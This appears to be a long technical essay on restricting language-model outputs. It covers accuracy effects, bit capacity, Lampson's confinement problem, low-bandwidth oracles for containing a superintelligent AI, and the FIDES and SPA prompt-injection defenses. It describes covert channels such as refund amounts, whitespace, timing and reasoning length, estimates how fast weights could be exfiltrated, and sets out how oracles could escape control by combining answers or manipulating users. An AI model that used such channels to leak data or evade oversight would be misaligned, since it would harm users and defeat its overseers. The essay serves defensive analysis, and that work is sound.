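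Whether a strong model loses accuracy also seems to depend on how hard the task and the form are. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) used a long JSON form that required a restatement of the problem, the known values, an approach and a check of every step. On hard competition problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did equally well with and without the form, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 89% to 53%. Much of Haiku's loss came from running out of tokens before it finished, which may explain why Lee and colleagues found no loss for Haiku 4.5 with a simpler form. Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, lost 5 points on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, but this was a difference of only 7 problems out of 133.

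### Why the theorem and the newest results agree

Nguyen and colleagues compare outputs with and without masking while keeping the prompt, the expected format and the model's earlier reasoning the same. They prove that masking cannot make the correct answer less likely under these conditions, as long as the constraint permits that answer. Masking divides the probability of every permitted output by numbers no greater than 1, so each probability stays the same or rises.

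This is consistent with the distortion that masking causes. In the earlier example, if the valid output that starts with B is the correct one, masking raises its probability from 36% to 40%, while rejection sampling would raise it to 86%. The proof shows only that masking does no worse than an unrestricted model whose invalid outputs count as wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues had ten open models solve the problems and an eleventh extract answers from their reasoning. On the last-letter task, they let six Qwen models reason freely and constrained only the extracted plain-text answer, which raised accuracy by 3 to 6 points. Most of the benefit came from ruling out impossible answers, for example by requiring exactly four letters when the question contained four names. Across their tests, such rules raised accuracy by as much as 17.4 points. Reasoning inside a JSON field often still did worse than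 free reasoning, but they attribute most of that gap to the different prompts and formats.

The researchers also tried constraining the reasoning itself by forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step". This generally helped, but it lowered one model's score on the 2026 AIME by 6.6 points. Their proof doesn't cover constraints on reasoning, because a rule that removes bad lines of reasoning can also remove good ones.

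The proof of Nguyen and colleagues is compatible with the theorem of Banerjee and colleagues because it holds the reasoning fixed. Suppose the refund assistant first writes 500 words tracing the exchange records and finds that the warranty is still valid. The proof shows that, given those 500 words, a mask that requires one of the 603 outputs cannot reduce the chance of the correct one. Banerjee and colleagues consider an assistant that cannot write the 500 words. It may be unable to find the right answer, in which case no method of picking its final tokens will reliably help.

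Ray's calendar result is harder to reconcile with the proof. The model already followed the format every time without masking, so masking should have removed very little. The enforced version may have required a different order or spacing of the fields, which would have excluded the model's usual way of writing a correct entry. The proof doesn't cover constraints that exclude the correct output. Ray also found that one small model's accuracy depended on which software did the constrained decoding, so such technical details can affect accuracy.

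### What models can solve at once

A developer can make a model answer almost immediately by turning off its thinking and permitting only the answer. Fan tested a similar restriction on GPT-4o mini. The model solved 60% of a set of hard competition problems when it could reason freely. When the service forced it to submit its answer through a function call, it wrote the function's arguments without reasoning first, and accuracy fell to 10%. When the call was optional, the model mostly ignored the function and wrote out its reasoning, and accuracy was 57%.

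Newer models can solve longer problems without writing out their reasoning. Redwood Research's *Measuring no-CoT math time horizon* estimates how long a mathematics problem must take a human before a model that has to answer immediately fails half the time. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, was 3.5 minutes, and the figure had been doubling about every nine months across successive models. The absolute figure is uncertain because the human times are Opus 4.5's estimates of how long a typical AIME participant would need. Still, many refund complaints probably take an employee no more than 3.5 minutes.

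Models can also gain from tokens that have nothing to do with the problem. In Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens*, Opus 4.5 had to answer immediately. Adding filler such as "1 2 3" to the prompt before the answer raised its accuracy on fairly easy competition problems from 45% to 51%. Repeating the problem several times had a similar effect. According to the post, models released before 2024 gained nothing from filler.

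Filler can help because the model does some computation at every position in the text, and the answer can draw on all of those computations. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that filler raised accuracy when it came between the question and the answer, but not when it came before the question. This is expected because a position in these models can use only the text before it, so computation on filler that precedes the question can't use the question. On a task that required recalling two facts and adding them, 50 dots raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and counting to 50 raised the accuracy of Kimi, another open model, from 27.3% to 35.6%.

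Filler does not help reliably, though. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), it helped Qwen3-235B to count variables but not to do arithmetic, and it never matched written reasoning. With the newer Qwen3.5-397B, Fibonacci numbers as filler improved multiplication by 1.5%, while lists of animals or colours reduced accuracy to almost zero. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found gains of up to 12.4 points on multiple-choice questions. The gains were mostly smaller in larger models, and too many padding tokens made most models much worse.

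This is consistent with the theorem. Filler fixed in advance lets the model do more computation in parallel, but the model can't use it to write down a result and continue from there. If the amount of filler grows no faster than some power of the input's length, the corresponding circuit gets larger but no deeper, and the problems it can solve stay within TC0. Filler might therefore help the refund assistant combine several facts about an order, but it wouldn't let the assistant follow arbitrarily long exchange records.

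This changes if the model chooses the symbols itself, because it can then use them to store intermediate results. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) trains models to reason in reserved tokens that don't correspond to words, and a reader could mistake a sequence of them for filler. A grammar that permits strings of seemingly meaningless symbols before the answer may therefore leave as much room for reasoning as one that permits English. JSON allows unlimited whitespace, so even the refund schema permits infinitely many outputs unless the software fixes the spacing. Banerjee and colleagues leave open whether their theorem extends to infinite sets of permitted outputs.

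### Restricting the reasoning as well

How the schema affects the refund assistant's computation depends mostly on settings outside it. With hidden thinking turned on, the assistant can trace a thousand exchange records before it outputs a decision.

A developer who wants the restriction to limit computation too would have to turn off the model's thinking, remove any free text before the answer, keep the spacing fixed and stop the software from feeding earlier outputs back to the model. This would make many answers worse, including harmless ones, and the model could still use everything its layers compute while reading the complaint. If Redwood Research's trend has continued, the amount a model can compute this way has grown considerably since Opus 4.5.

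## How much information a restricted output can carry

Only a decision and an amount reach the shop's payment program, however long the refund assistant reasons about the exchange records. The number of permitted combinations limits how much information they can carry. A developer can calculate this limit in advance because it is the same for every model and every complaint. But the calculation covers only one output at a time, and a few bits can be enough to do harm.

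### The capacity of the refund assistant

If a permitted set P has |P| members, the capacity of one output in bits is

C = log₂ |P|.

One bit distinguishes two possibilities, and each further bit doubles that number. The refund assistant's 603 permitted outputs give it a capacity of about 9.24 bits, and the tighter version with 203 outputs has about 7.67 bits.

The capacities of independent fields add. The decision contributes log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and the amount log₂ 201, or 7.65 bits. Each character in the note has 95 possible values and contributes 6.57 bits, so 200 characters contribute about 1,314 bits. Counting shorter notes adds less than a tenth of a bit. An output with a note can therefore carry about 1,323 bits in total.

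Outputs usually carry less than this, because a reader can partly guess them. If the options have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, the average information is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all of them. In the broken-lamp example, masking left probabilities of about 0.69, 0.23 and 0.08 for the three decisions, which gives about 1.1 bits instead of 1.58. A note in ordinary English also carries far less than 1,314 bits, because most strings of characters aren't English. For a security guarantee, a developer should still use the capacity, since an attacker who controls the model can make it choose improbable outputs.

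Optional formatting increases the amount of information an output can carry. If the grammar allows an optional space after each colon and comma in `{"decision":"approve","amount":35}`, there are three places for a space and eight ways to write every output. This brings the total to 4,824 possible outputs and adds 3 bits. The payment program ignores spaces, so the extra bits can't change a refund, but a log that stores the raw text would keep them. The shop can remove the extra bits by reading the two values and writing a new output from them.

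Capacity also grows with the number of outputs. A thousand outputs can carry about 9,236 bits, enough for 1,400 printable characters. If the shop handles a thousand complaints a day, the assistant could encode a message of that length in its outputs every day without breaking the schema.

### The confinement problem

Computer scientists worried about such leaks long before language models existed. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs another person's program on confidential data. An operating system can stop the program from opening files the customer has not shared. Lampson asked how to stop it from passing the shared data to the program's owner, and called this the confinement problem.

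In one of Lampson's examples, a program can leak a customer's data through the bill. The program's owner has to receive a copy, so the program can encode the data in the amount. Restricting the form of the bill could reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but Lampson thought eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures.

The refund amount can leak data in the same way. Suppose the assistant can see other customers' card numbers, and an attacker hides instructions in a series of complaints. A 16-digit card number contains about 53 bits, so six outputs are enough to reveal one if the attacker sees both fields of each output.

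Information can also leak through what Lampson called covert channels, which were never meant to carry it. For example, a program can vary how heavily it uses the processor, and another program on the same machine can detect this from its own speed. The signal is noisy, but with a suitable code, any nonzero effect can carry a message reliably.

Language models have similar channels, including the time before an answer arrives and the bill, because AI companies usually charge by the token and count hidden reasoning. If the reasoning can take any number of tokens up to 16,000, its length can carry about 14 bits. That is more than the refund assistant's answer carries, though only someone who sees the usage figures could read it.

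Under Lampson's rules for confinement, a confined program must keep no memory between calls, since it could otherwise store data until its owner next uses it. Cutting it off from all other programs would prevent leaks but is impractical, so the caller should determine everything that could serve as a signal. For example, the caller could calculate the bill from a published price list, and the operating system could slow the program down so that its running time carries no information.

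The shop could apply this rule by letting the payment program calculate every refund from the order record. The assistant would then choose only among "approve", "deny" and "escalate", which would reduce its capacity to 1.58 bits. This would probably also prevent many mistakes in refund amounts, but the assistant could no longer offer a partial refund for a scratched lamp.

Lampson's less demanding alternative is to accept some leakage and limit the capacity of the covert channels. This requires listing the channels, and Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify them all in even a moderately complex system. So 9.24 bits is an upper limit only for the two fields, and the system as a whole may leak more.

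### Oracles with a list of allowed answers

Some AI safety researchers have considered limiting output capacity to control a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than people. Even a system that can only answer questions, which they call an oracle, could be dangerous, because a sufficiently clever answer might persuade its users to give it more power. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) lists some proposed controls, including allowing only yes-or-no answers and resetting the system after each question.

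In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) analyse this idea under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and always seeks the highest reward, that escaping gives it the highest reward possible, and that at least one string it could output would eventually lead to its escape. An unrestricted oracle would output such a string.

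A "low-bandwidth oracle" can choose only from a list of answers that its designers believe to be safe. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". To allow more general answers, the designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter messages.

For example, L could be a list of companies, and the oracle's task could be to name the one whose shares will do best over the next week. If the chosen company ends up in place r, the oracle receives a reward of

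R = (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1),

which is 1 for the best company and 0 for the worst.

The reward has to be episodic, meaning that the oracle optimizes only the reward for its next answer. An oracle that also optimized later rewards could give a series of individually safe answers that are dangerous together.

The same problem arises with several oracles. Suppose the designers trust messages of up to 5 bits but need 10 bits to answer a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each would choose from 32 safe messages, but together they would choose from 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations that nobody has checked. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this safe if the designers can verify and reward the first half before they run the second oracle. Otherwise the two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message, because an escape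 would reward both.

There is no obvious way to estimate K. Armstrong and O'Rourke say it's unclear how easily an oracle could manipulate people through its answers. The length of an answer may also be a poor guide to its danger. Naming one of 500 companies takes less than 9 bits, but if investors trust the oracle, its answer may raise the company's share price. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking questions whose best answer doesn't depend on whether people hear it.

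Another proposal, the "counterfactual oracle", needs no limit on the length of its answers. The system hides a few randomly chosen answers from everyone, and a program scores them later. The oracle earns rewards only for hidden answers, so it gains nothing by manipulating a reader. This works only for questions whose answers a program can score, such as the price of a share next month.

Nobody knows how closely future systems will resemble the single-minded reward seeker assumed here, but the warning about combinations doesn't depend on that assumption. In the card number example, the motive is a human attacker's, and no single refund looks suspicious.

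### From yes-or-no answers to a full solution

Combining small answers is also a standard technique in computer science. Solving a search problem means finding a solution, while solving a decision problem means only determining whether one exists. For many problems, a system that solves the decision version can also be used to find a solution.

The classic example is satisfiability. Given a logical formula, the decision problem is whether some choice of true and false for its variables makes the whole formula true. Consider

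(x or y) and (not x or not y) and (not y or z).

Suppose a model may answer only "yes" or "no", and ordinary software asks the questions. Four are enough:

1. Can the formula be true at all? Yes.
2. Can it be true if x is true? Yes, so the software fixes x as true.
3. Can it be true if x and y are both true? No, because the second part would be false. The software fixes y as false.
4. Can it be true if x is true, y is false and z is true? Yes, so the software fixes z as true.

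The solution is x true, y false and z true. A formula with n variables takes n + 1 questions. With 1,000 variables there are 2^1000 possible assignments, but 1,001 correct answers are enough to find one that works, if one exists. Engineers can translate many scheduling, design and planning problems into satisfiability problems, so a model that outputs only "yes" and "no" could still help somebody find a complete timetable or circuit.

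The same method works for text. Seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish 128 possibilities, enough to identify one of 95 characters. A user could get a 200-character note from the model with 1,400 questions. Asking them by hand would be slow, but a program could do it easily unless the service limits the number of requests. Feeding each answer into the next question can also let a system carry out computations.

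Checking the result can greatly reduce how much information the model can hide in it. Four yes-or-no answers can carry 4 bits. But once the first answer is "yes", the software can test the finished assignment against the formula, and only three of the eight assignments pass. A dishonest model could still choose among those three, and that choice can carry log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. For example, if it falsely answered "no" to the second question, the software would set x to false and could arrive at another valid solution, with y and z both true. If the formula had only one solution, the test would leave the model no choice.

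The check does not help if the model falsely answers "no" to the first question. The software would then conclude that no solution exists, and there is no known quick way to disprove this for large formulas.

### Trusting small outputs more in FIDES

An agent that reads email is of little use if its actions can't depend on the emails' content. Costa and colleagues built FIDES for agents that might read hidden instructions. They use capacity, the amount of information an output can carry, to decide how much influence untrusted text may have.

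FIDES keeps untrusted data out of the main model's conversation. When a tool returns an email from an unknown sender, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool, so it can forward the email to a colleague without reading it.

Some tasks require the agent to know something about the content. Suppose a user asks it to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The steps are:

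1. The agent fetches the emails, and FIDES stores their text in variables.
2. A separate "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the text and determines whether it contains a meeting request. Constrained decoding allows only "true" or "false".
3. The main model looks at this one value.
4. If the value is "true", the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
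5. The main model passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

The labels that FIDES uses to mark untrusted data also record the data's type, and Costa and colleagues rank the types by how much information they can carry. A Boolean (true or false) ranks lowest, followed by an enumeration (a choice from a fixed list) and then a string of free text. A policy can then let an untrusted Boolean influence an important action but block an untrusted string. Costa and colleagues argue that this limits the untrusted text's influence to 1 bit. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) proposes a similar rule, under which the agent that reads untrusted data can send only certain data types, and no free text, to the agent that chooses actions.

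The limit of 1 bit applies to each Boolean separately. When FIDES combines two labels, it keeps the higher type, so a hundred Booleans are still labeled "Boolean" even though together they can carry 100 bits. This resembles the problem of the two oracles but seems less dangerous here because the main model chooses the questions. An attacker can affect the answer to "Is there a meeting request?", but nothing prompts the main model to interpret a series of such answers as a coded instruction.

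The details of the event may be a bigger concern, because they come from the untrusted email, where the attacker can put any date or participant. For many tools, including the payment tool, the policies that Costa and colleagues tested check whether the decision to call the tool was trusted, but not where the arguments came from. An attacker's invoice could therefore, in principle, supply the account number for a payment that the user requested. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could require trusted arguments too.

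They tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack tasks in four simulated environments. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES, excluding cases the benchmark had misjudged. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either agent. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

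| Agent and model | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks, GPT-4o | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks, GPT-4o | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks, GPT-4o | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| FIDES, with checks, o1 | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

Averaged over the four environments, the basic agent with GPT-4o completed 84% of the tasks without checks and 42% with them. FIDES with checks completed 50%. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES reached 61%, while the basic agent without checks stayed at 84%. FIDES with checks therefore trailed the unchecked basic agent by 34 percentage points with GPT-4o and 23 with o1. FIDES failed some tasks by design. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is supposed to prevent.

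These results provide little evidence about whether low-capacity outputs deserve more trust. Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of the version they tested because they found it unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks. The experiment tested the hidden variables and the policy checks, so the argument about Booleans remains mostly theoretical.

FIDES also leaves some of Lampson's channels open. It controls the data an agent sends, but an observer who sees which tools the agent calls may be able to infer something confidential from the sequence. The formal model also excludes timing and the size of network packets. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee but found it too restrictive, because it would essentially forbid an agent from taking any publicly visible action after using a tool that may read secrets.

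*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), a later design, treats a small output as no more trustworthy than a large one. It also uses a quarantined model with an output schema, but the model's output keeps the labels of everything the model has read. A Boolean from an untrusted email is therefore as untrusted as the email, and so is any action that depends on the Boolean. If the calendar tool requires trusted inputs, SPA rejects the plan for the meeting before anything runs.

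Enforcing the labels this strictly reduced SPA's completion rate on AgentDojo from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because many legitimate tasks require an agent to act on outside information. This result is hard to compare directly with the one for FIDES, because SPA also fixes its whole plan in advance and uses different policies. Still, the drop suggests why a developer might be willing to trust a single bit.

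### Bits and stakes

Limiting capacity is most useful against harms that require a lot of data. The clearest example is the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A copy of a model with a trillion weights, each stored in 8 bits, takes up 8 trillion bits. The table shows how many outputs the refund assistant would need to send that copy, and some smaller items, if every output used its full capacity.

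| Item | Bits | Outputs without a note | Outputs with a note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval or denial of a loan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 16-digit card number | 53 | 6 | 1 |
| 128-bit encryption key | 128 | 14 | 1 |
| Solution to a formula with 1,000 variables | 1,000 | 109 | 1 |
| Weights of the model | 8 trillion | 870 billion | 6 billion |

At 10,000 complaints a day, sending the weights without the note would take more than 200,000 years, but sending the encryption key would take only minutes. Low capacity therefore makes it infeasible to copy a large model but does little to protect a short secret such as a password.

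*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Anthropic has begun to limit how fast data can leave the secure computing environments that hold its model weights. Because the weights are large, a low enough limit would give Anthropic time to detect and block a theft even if the attacker had already broken into much of its system. Anthropic described the controls as preliminary and more experimental than its other measures. It gave no figure for the limit, but expected to reach low enough limits "over time".

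The hypothetical 8 trillion bits would take a little over two hours to send out over a gigabit-per-second connection, and about three months at a megabit per second.

A company that runs a popular chatbot can't set a very low limit on outgoing data, because it has to send answers to its users. With a vocabulary of 128,000, each token can carry about 17 bits, so a service that sends a trillion tokens a day can carry about 17 trillion bits a day, twice the size of the weights in the example. An attacker could use only a fraction of this capacity without turning the answers into nonsense, but even 1% would be enough to send the weights in 47 days.

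At the other end of the table, one bit can deny somebody a loan. One bit is enough because the bank's software already contains the applicant's name, the amount and the steps to take after a denial. The bit only selects between outcomes that other people have prepared. Its capacity limits the number of possible outcomes, but not how much they differ.

A small number of outcomes is still useful in practice because a developer can check them all. The shop can run its payment program on each of the 603 outputs and confirm that none pays out more than 200 euros. It could never do this for every possible note. But the check covers only one complaint, and two complaints have 603 × 603 = 363,609 possible pairs of outputs. To control the total paid across complaints, the shop needs a limit on accumulated refunds.

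The size of the permitted set also does not determine who gets which outcome. Suppose a bank describes each applicant with 20 yes-or-no facts. There are about a million possible descriptions, and the system can only approve or deny each one, so it could follow any of 2 to the power of about a million lending policies. Some of these policies are fair and others reject everyone from a particular district, but all have a capacity of 1 bit per applicant. To tell them apart, the bank has to examine which applicants the system approves.

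## Universal computation with a small output vocabulary

Many small outputs can add up to a long message. If software stores a model's outputs and feeds them back to it, those outputs can also serve as the steps of a computation. Between 2023 and 2026, the computer scientist Dale Schuurmans and several co-workers proved that existing language models in such a loop are computationally universal, which means they can carry out any algorithm given enough time and memory. Each proof needs at most a few hundred different outputs.

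The argument that output restrictions narrow very little fails for many ordinary systems, including the refund assistant. These proofs seem to support the argument, but they are not enough to establish it.

### A language model as a processor

A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, each with one symbol, and a head that sits over one cell. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. At each step it reads the symbol under the head and looks up that symbol and the current state in a table. The table gives the symbol to write, whether to move the head one cell left or right, and the next state. A universal Turing machine can imitate every other Turing machine, because its tape can hold a description of the machine to imitate. The proofs all use a universal machine called U15,2, whose table has only 30 entries, one for each combination of its 15 states and two symbols.

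Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, made Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B act as this table. A deterministic model that accepts only a limited length of input is equivalent to a finite automaton, so it cannot be universal by itself. Schuurmans therefore connected it to an external memory that could grow without limit. Each step of the loop works as follows:

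1. Software fetches the prompt for the current state from memory and inserts the symbol under the head.
2. The model writes a short line of code. In state A with the symbol 0, for example, the line means "write 0, move right, go to state B".
3. Software finds these instructions by simple pattern matching, updates the memory and fetches the prompt for state B.

Schuurmans kept the pattern matching simple enough for a finite automaton, so that the universality would not come from the surrounding software's processing. The proof needed only 29 tests, because one state does the same thing for both symbols, and the model passed them all. Every step of every computation is one of these 29 cases, so the model will run every computation correctly if it always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

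The table contains 23 different results, including the instruction to halt, so the model needs far fewer outputs than the refund assistant's 603.

Getting the model to pass was difficult. Schuurmans describes its behaviour as brittle and did not succeed with every model. Flan-U-PaLM could not reliably follow instructions of the form "if this, then that, otherwise something else", so Schuurmans rewrote them without the "otherwise". This weakness does not invalidate the proof, which requires only the 29 correct answers.

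### Text as memory

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, replaced the external memory with the text itself. Their method relies on Lag systems, a simple model of computation that Hao Wang introduced in 1963. A Lag system repeatedly reads the first few symbols of a text, finds the rule for them, adds the symbols given by that rule to the end of the text, and deletes the first symbol.

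A toy example has two symbols and four rules: aa→b, ab→a, ba→b and bb→a. Each rule reads two symbols and appends one. Starting from aab, it runs like this:

| Text | Symbols read | Symbol appended | New text |
|---|---|---|---|
| aab | aa | b | abb |
| abb | ab | a | bba |
| bba | bb | a | baa |
| baa | ba | b | aab |

After four steps the text is aab again, and the cycle repeats forever. This toy example shows the mechanism but is not universal, because each step adds one symbol and removes one, so the text always has three letters. There are only eight such texts, and the four missing from the table all join the same cycle after one step.

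A universal system needs more symbols, so that some of them can mark the position of the Turing machine's head. Suppose the text is A B C* D, where the star marks the head, and the head has to move one cell to the left. The system reads A and B. Neither has a star, so it moves A to the end. It then reads B and C*, and moves B to the end with a star added. Next it reads C* and D, and moves C to the end without its star. The text is now D A B* C. The letters are in the same circular order, but the star has moved from C to B.

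Moving the head to the right is much slower than moving it to the left. When the system rewrites a symbol, it has access to the symbol's right-hand neighbour but not the left-hand one, so a star can only move left. To reach the cell on its right, the star has to go all the way round the circle, and the system needs more markers to record where it started. Each step is a separate call to the language model. For a text of n symbols, a move to the left takes n − 1 steps, while a move to the right takes n(n − 1)² + n + 1. With 100 symbols, that is 99 calls to move left and 980,201 to move right.

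If each rule appends exactly one symbol, as in the toy example, the text cannot grow. Schuurmans and colleagues show that such a system can still imitate a linear bounded automaton, a Turing machine whose tape is limited to the length of its input. Imitating a Turing machine with an unlimited tape requires a few rules that append two symbols. Their full system has 2,027 rules over 262 symbols, and they found a single prompt that made Gemini 1.5 Pro apply every rule correctly.

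### A universal machine with 249 symbols

In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) reduced the system to 1,857 rules over 249 symbols. Fourteen of the rules append two symbols, and the rest append one. The researchers used Llama 4, whose weights Meta has published, partly because Google had retired the Gemini model they used earlier and nobody could check that result any more.

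At each step, software sends the model a fixed prompt containing all the rules, followed by the two symbols at the front of the text. The model replies with one or two symbols and a marker that ends its answer. The software appends the symbols to the text and moves forward one position. An automated search found the prompt by trial and error, using the rules the model still got wrong as feedback. With the final prompt, Llama 4 applied all 1,857 rules correctly.

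The refund assistant's schema permits enough outputs for this. The 249 single symbols and at most 14 different pairs make at most 263 outputs, and somebody could match each to a different one of the 603 refunds, so that "deny, 17 euros" stood for the seventeenth symbol. Even "yes" and "no" would be enough, because the model could spell out each output in nine calls if the software showed it the answers so far.

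The proof depends on the model never making a mistake. Lewandowski and colleagues always took the most probable token and fixed every source of randomness, so that each rule would give the same output every time. If a model got one call in 10,000 wrong, it would make about 98 errors in the 980,201 calls needed for the move described above, and a single wrong symbol can ruin the rest of the computation.

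Lewandowski and colleagues also tested networks with random weights, which cannot follow a prompt. They kept those weights fixed and trained a small encoder network to turn each of the 249 symbols into an input for the random network, and a small decoder network to turn its outputs back into symbols. They tried three types of network with 30 random starting points. Once the networks were large enough, every run produced an encoder and a decoder that made all 1,857 rules work.

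Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training improves a model's "programmability" but does not make the model universal. Programmability here means how easily a person can find a prompt that produces the desired behaviour.

### The encoding argument

The case against output restrictions can be set out in four premises:

1. The restriction permits at least two distinguishable outputs, and the system can produce them repeatedly.
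2. A loop stores the outputs and feeds them back to the model.
3. An interpreter decodes the result and acts on it.
4. The model can do useful work through the encoding.

If all four hold, the argument goes, the restriction does not narrow what the system can accomplish. It may only make the system slower.

Nearly every restriction that leaves a system useful permits at least two outputs. If the refund assistant could output only "escalate", the shop could replace it with a rule that forwards every email. A developer has more control over how often the system produces an output, and limiting the number of calls also limits the loop.

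### Bounding the loop

The refund assistant as described so far has no loop. Each complaint starts a new conversation, and the model receives only the complaint and the order record. The assistant is therefore a finite automaton in Schuurmans's sense. If it must answer immediately, the limits on constant-depth circuits also apply.

A loop can appear without anyone planning it. If the order record lists earlier refunds, the shop's database stores the assistant's outputs and feeds them back to the assistant as input. The shop could limit this by showing only the total refunded so far, though even a total carries some information from one complaint to the next. Customers can also create a loop by copying each decision into their next complaint. A developer can't rule this out for any system that shows its outputs to people and lets them write the next input.

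But a customer who does this gains no computing power, because anyone who can copy hundreds of thousands of decisions into complaint forms surely has a phone that can run the same algorithm in a moment. At 10,000 complaints a day, the single move to the right on a text of 100 symbols would take 98 days. Schuurmans's first construction needs only one call to the model for each step of the Turing machine, but it relies on software that can fetch any item from memory. In general, the less the surrounding software does, the more often it must call the model.

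A loop with limited memory can still be general-purpose in the sense that people call laptops general-purpose. Universal computation strictly requires unlimited memory, which neither has. In practice, how much an agent can do through the encoding depends on the size of the limit. An agent that may take only 50 steps before losing everything it has stored can do very little, while one that runs for months with a large disk can do a great deal.

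### Decoding the result

A computation has an effect only if something acts on its result. The card game *Magic: The Gathering* is an unusually clear example, because its rules can implement any computation but can affect almost nothing outside the game.

Churchill, Biderman and Herrick (2019) built a universal Turing machine in the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, using only tournament-legal cards. It has two states and 18 symbols. The tape consists of creatures, and each creature's type stands for a symbol. For example, an Aetherborn is symbol 1, a Harpy is symbol 8 and a Sliver is symbol 18. Every creature has a number called toughness, and the creature dies if that number falls to zero. Toughness increases with distance from the head, so the creature under the head has toughness 2, its neighbours have 3, the next ones have 4, and so on. Creatures left of the head are green, and those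 to the right are white.

The machine's table consists of 36 cards, one for each combination of state and symbol. Certain other cards let a player change the wording of a card, so the players can make one of them create a white Sliver whenever an Aetherborn dies. One step of the computation then works like this:

1. A player called Alice has to play a card that lowers every creature's toughness by 2 for that turn. Only the creature under the head dies.
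2. The card for that type of creature creates a new one, which writes the new symbol. The new creature's colour determines which way the head moves.
3. Over the next turns, Alice has to play two more cards. Together they raise the toughness of the creatures on one side by 1 and lower it by 1 on the other, which shifts the whole tape by one cell.

If the machine halts, it creates a blue creature. This meets the last condition on another of Alice's cards, and she wins the game. If the machine never halts, the game is a draw under the rules for endless loops. No program can work out for every starting tape whether Alice will win, because such a program would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

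Each player always has exactly one legal move, so the permitted set has one member and a capacity of zero bits. The computation still proceeds because the rules of the game determine every step. Limiting the moves, even to one, therefore doesn't limit computation if the interpreter can compute by itself. In this respect, the encoding argument relies on a stronger assumption than necessary.

The machine could in principle factor an enormous number, but the answer would be a row of creatures on a table. To use it, somebody would have to know which symbol each creature stands for and how the program writes numbers. Without that person, the computation's only possible effects are that Alice wins or the game is a draw. Churchill and colleagues note that rules against slow play could prevent even this in an official tournament. *Riftbound is Turing Complete* (2026) reports the same kind of result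 for a newer card game, so *Magic* is not unique. Security researchers call unintended computers like these "weird machines".

The refund assistant's payment program is a much simpler interpreter than the rules of *Magic*. It reads a decision and an amount, then either pays or doesn't. Even if a thousand refunds happened to encode a program for breaking into a bank, the payment program would only pay the refunds. The encoded program could do harm only if somebody collected the amounts, decoded them and ran the result.

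Whether an encoded result has a decoder therefore depends on who receives the output. If only the payment program receives it, the developer can inspect that program to confirm that it decodes nothing. If a user also receives it, the user can write a decoder in a few lines of code, and the developer has no control over that decoder. Some interpreters, such as a computer's command line, already act on so many combinations of simple commands that nobody needs to add a decoder.

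The *Magic* result is also a warning to developers who want to predict what a system will do. Every move in the game is simple and forced, yet no general method can determine how the game ends. The same is true of any system whose outputs can feed back into it without limit. Limiting the number of steps removes this obstacle in principle, because a computer can then simulate every run to the end.

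### Universality is not competence

The untrained networks are the clearest evidence that universality is a poor predictor of what a model can usefully do. They can run any algorithm, but they cannot answer a customer's questions because they have learned nothing about lamps, warranties or English.

The model's knowledge also plays almost no part in the experiment with Llama 4. The prompt contains the rules, and the model finds the right one and copies out the result. A lookup table with 1,857 rows could do the same job with fewer mistakes. Any useful algorithm has to come from the person who writes the starting text, who could run it on an ordinary computer instead.

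Lewandowski and colleagues go further and argue that because a prompt exists for every computable behaviour, researchers cannot blame a model's failures at planning or mathematics on inherent computational limits. In principle, they argue, each failure is a failure to find the right prompt. This is true of a model in an unlimited loop, but the right prompt might have to spell out the entire algorithm in a code of 249 symbols, and it would then be strange to credit the model with solving the problem. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a survey, instead attributes such failures to the design of transformers, and says that letting a model write out its reasoning only partly helps.

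A proof that suitable weights or prompts exist does not show that a model can learn to use them. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models that learn to reason from examples of limited length can solve longer problems. It assumes an idealised form of training, standard ways of encoding each token's position, and a fixed set of symbols. Under these assumptions, it proves that a model can reliably extend its written reasoning to longer inputs only for problems in TC0, the class of constant-depth circuits that already limits what a model can answer without written reasoning.

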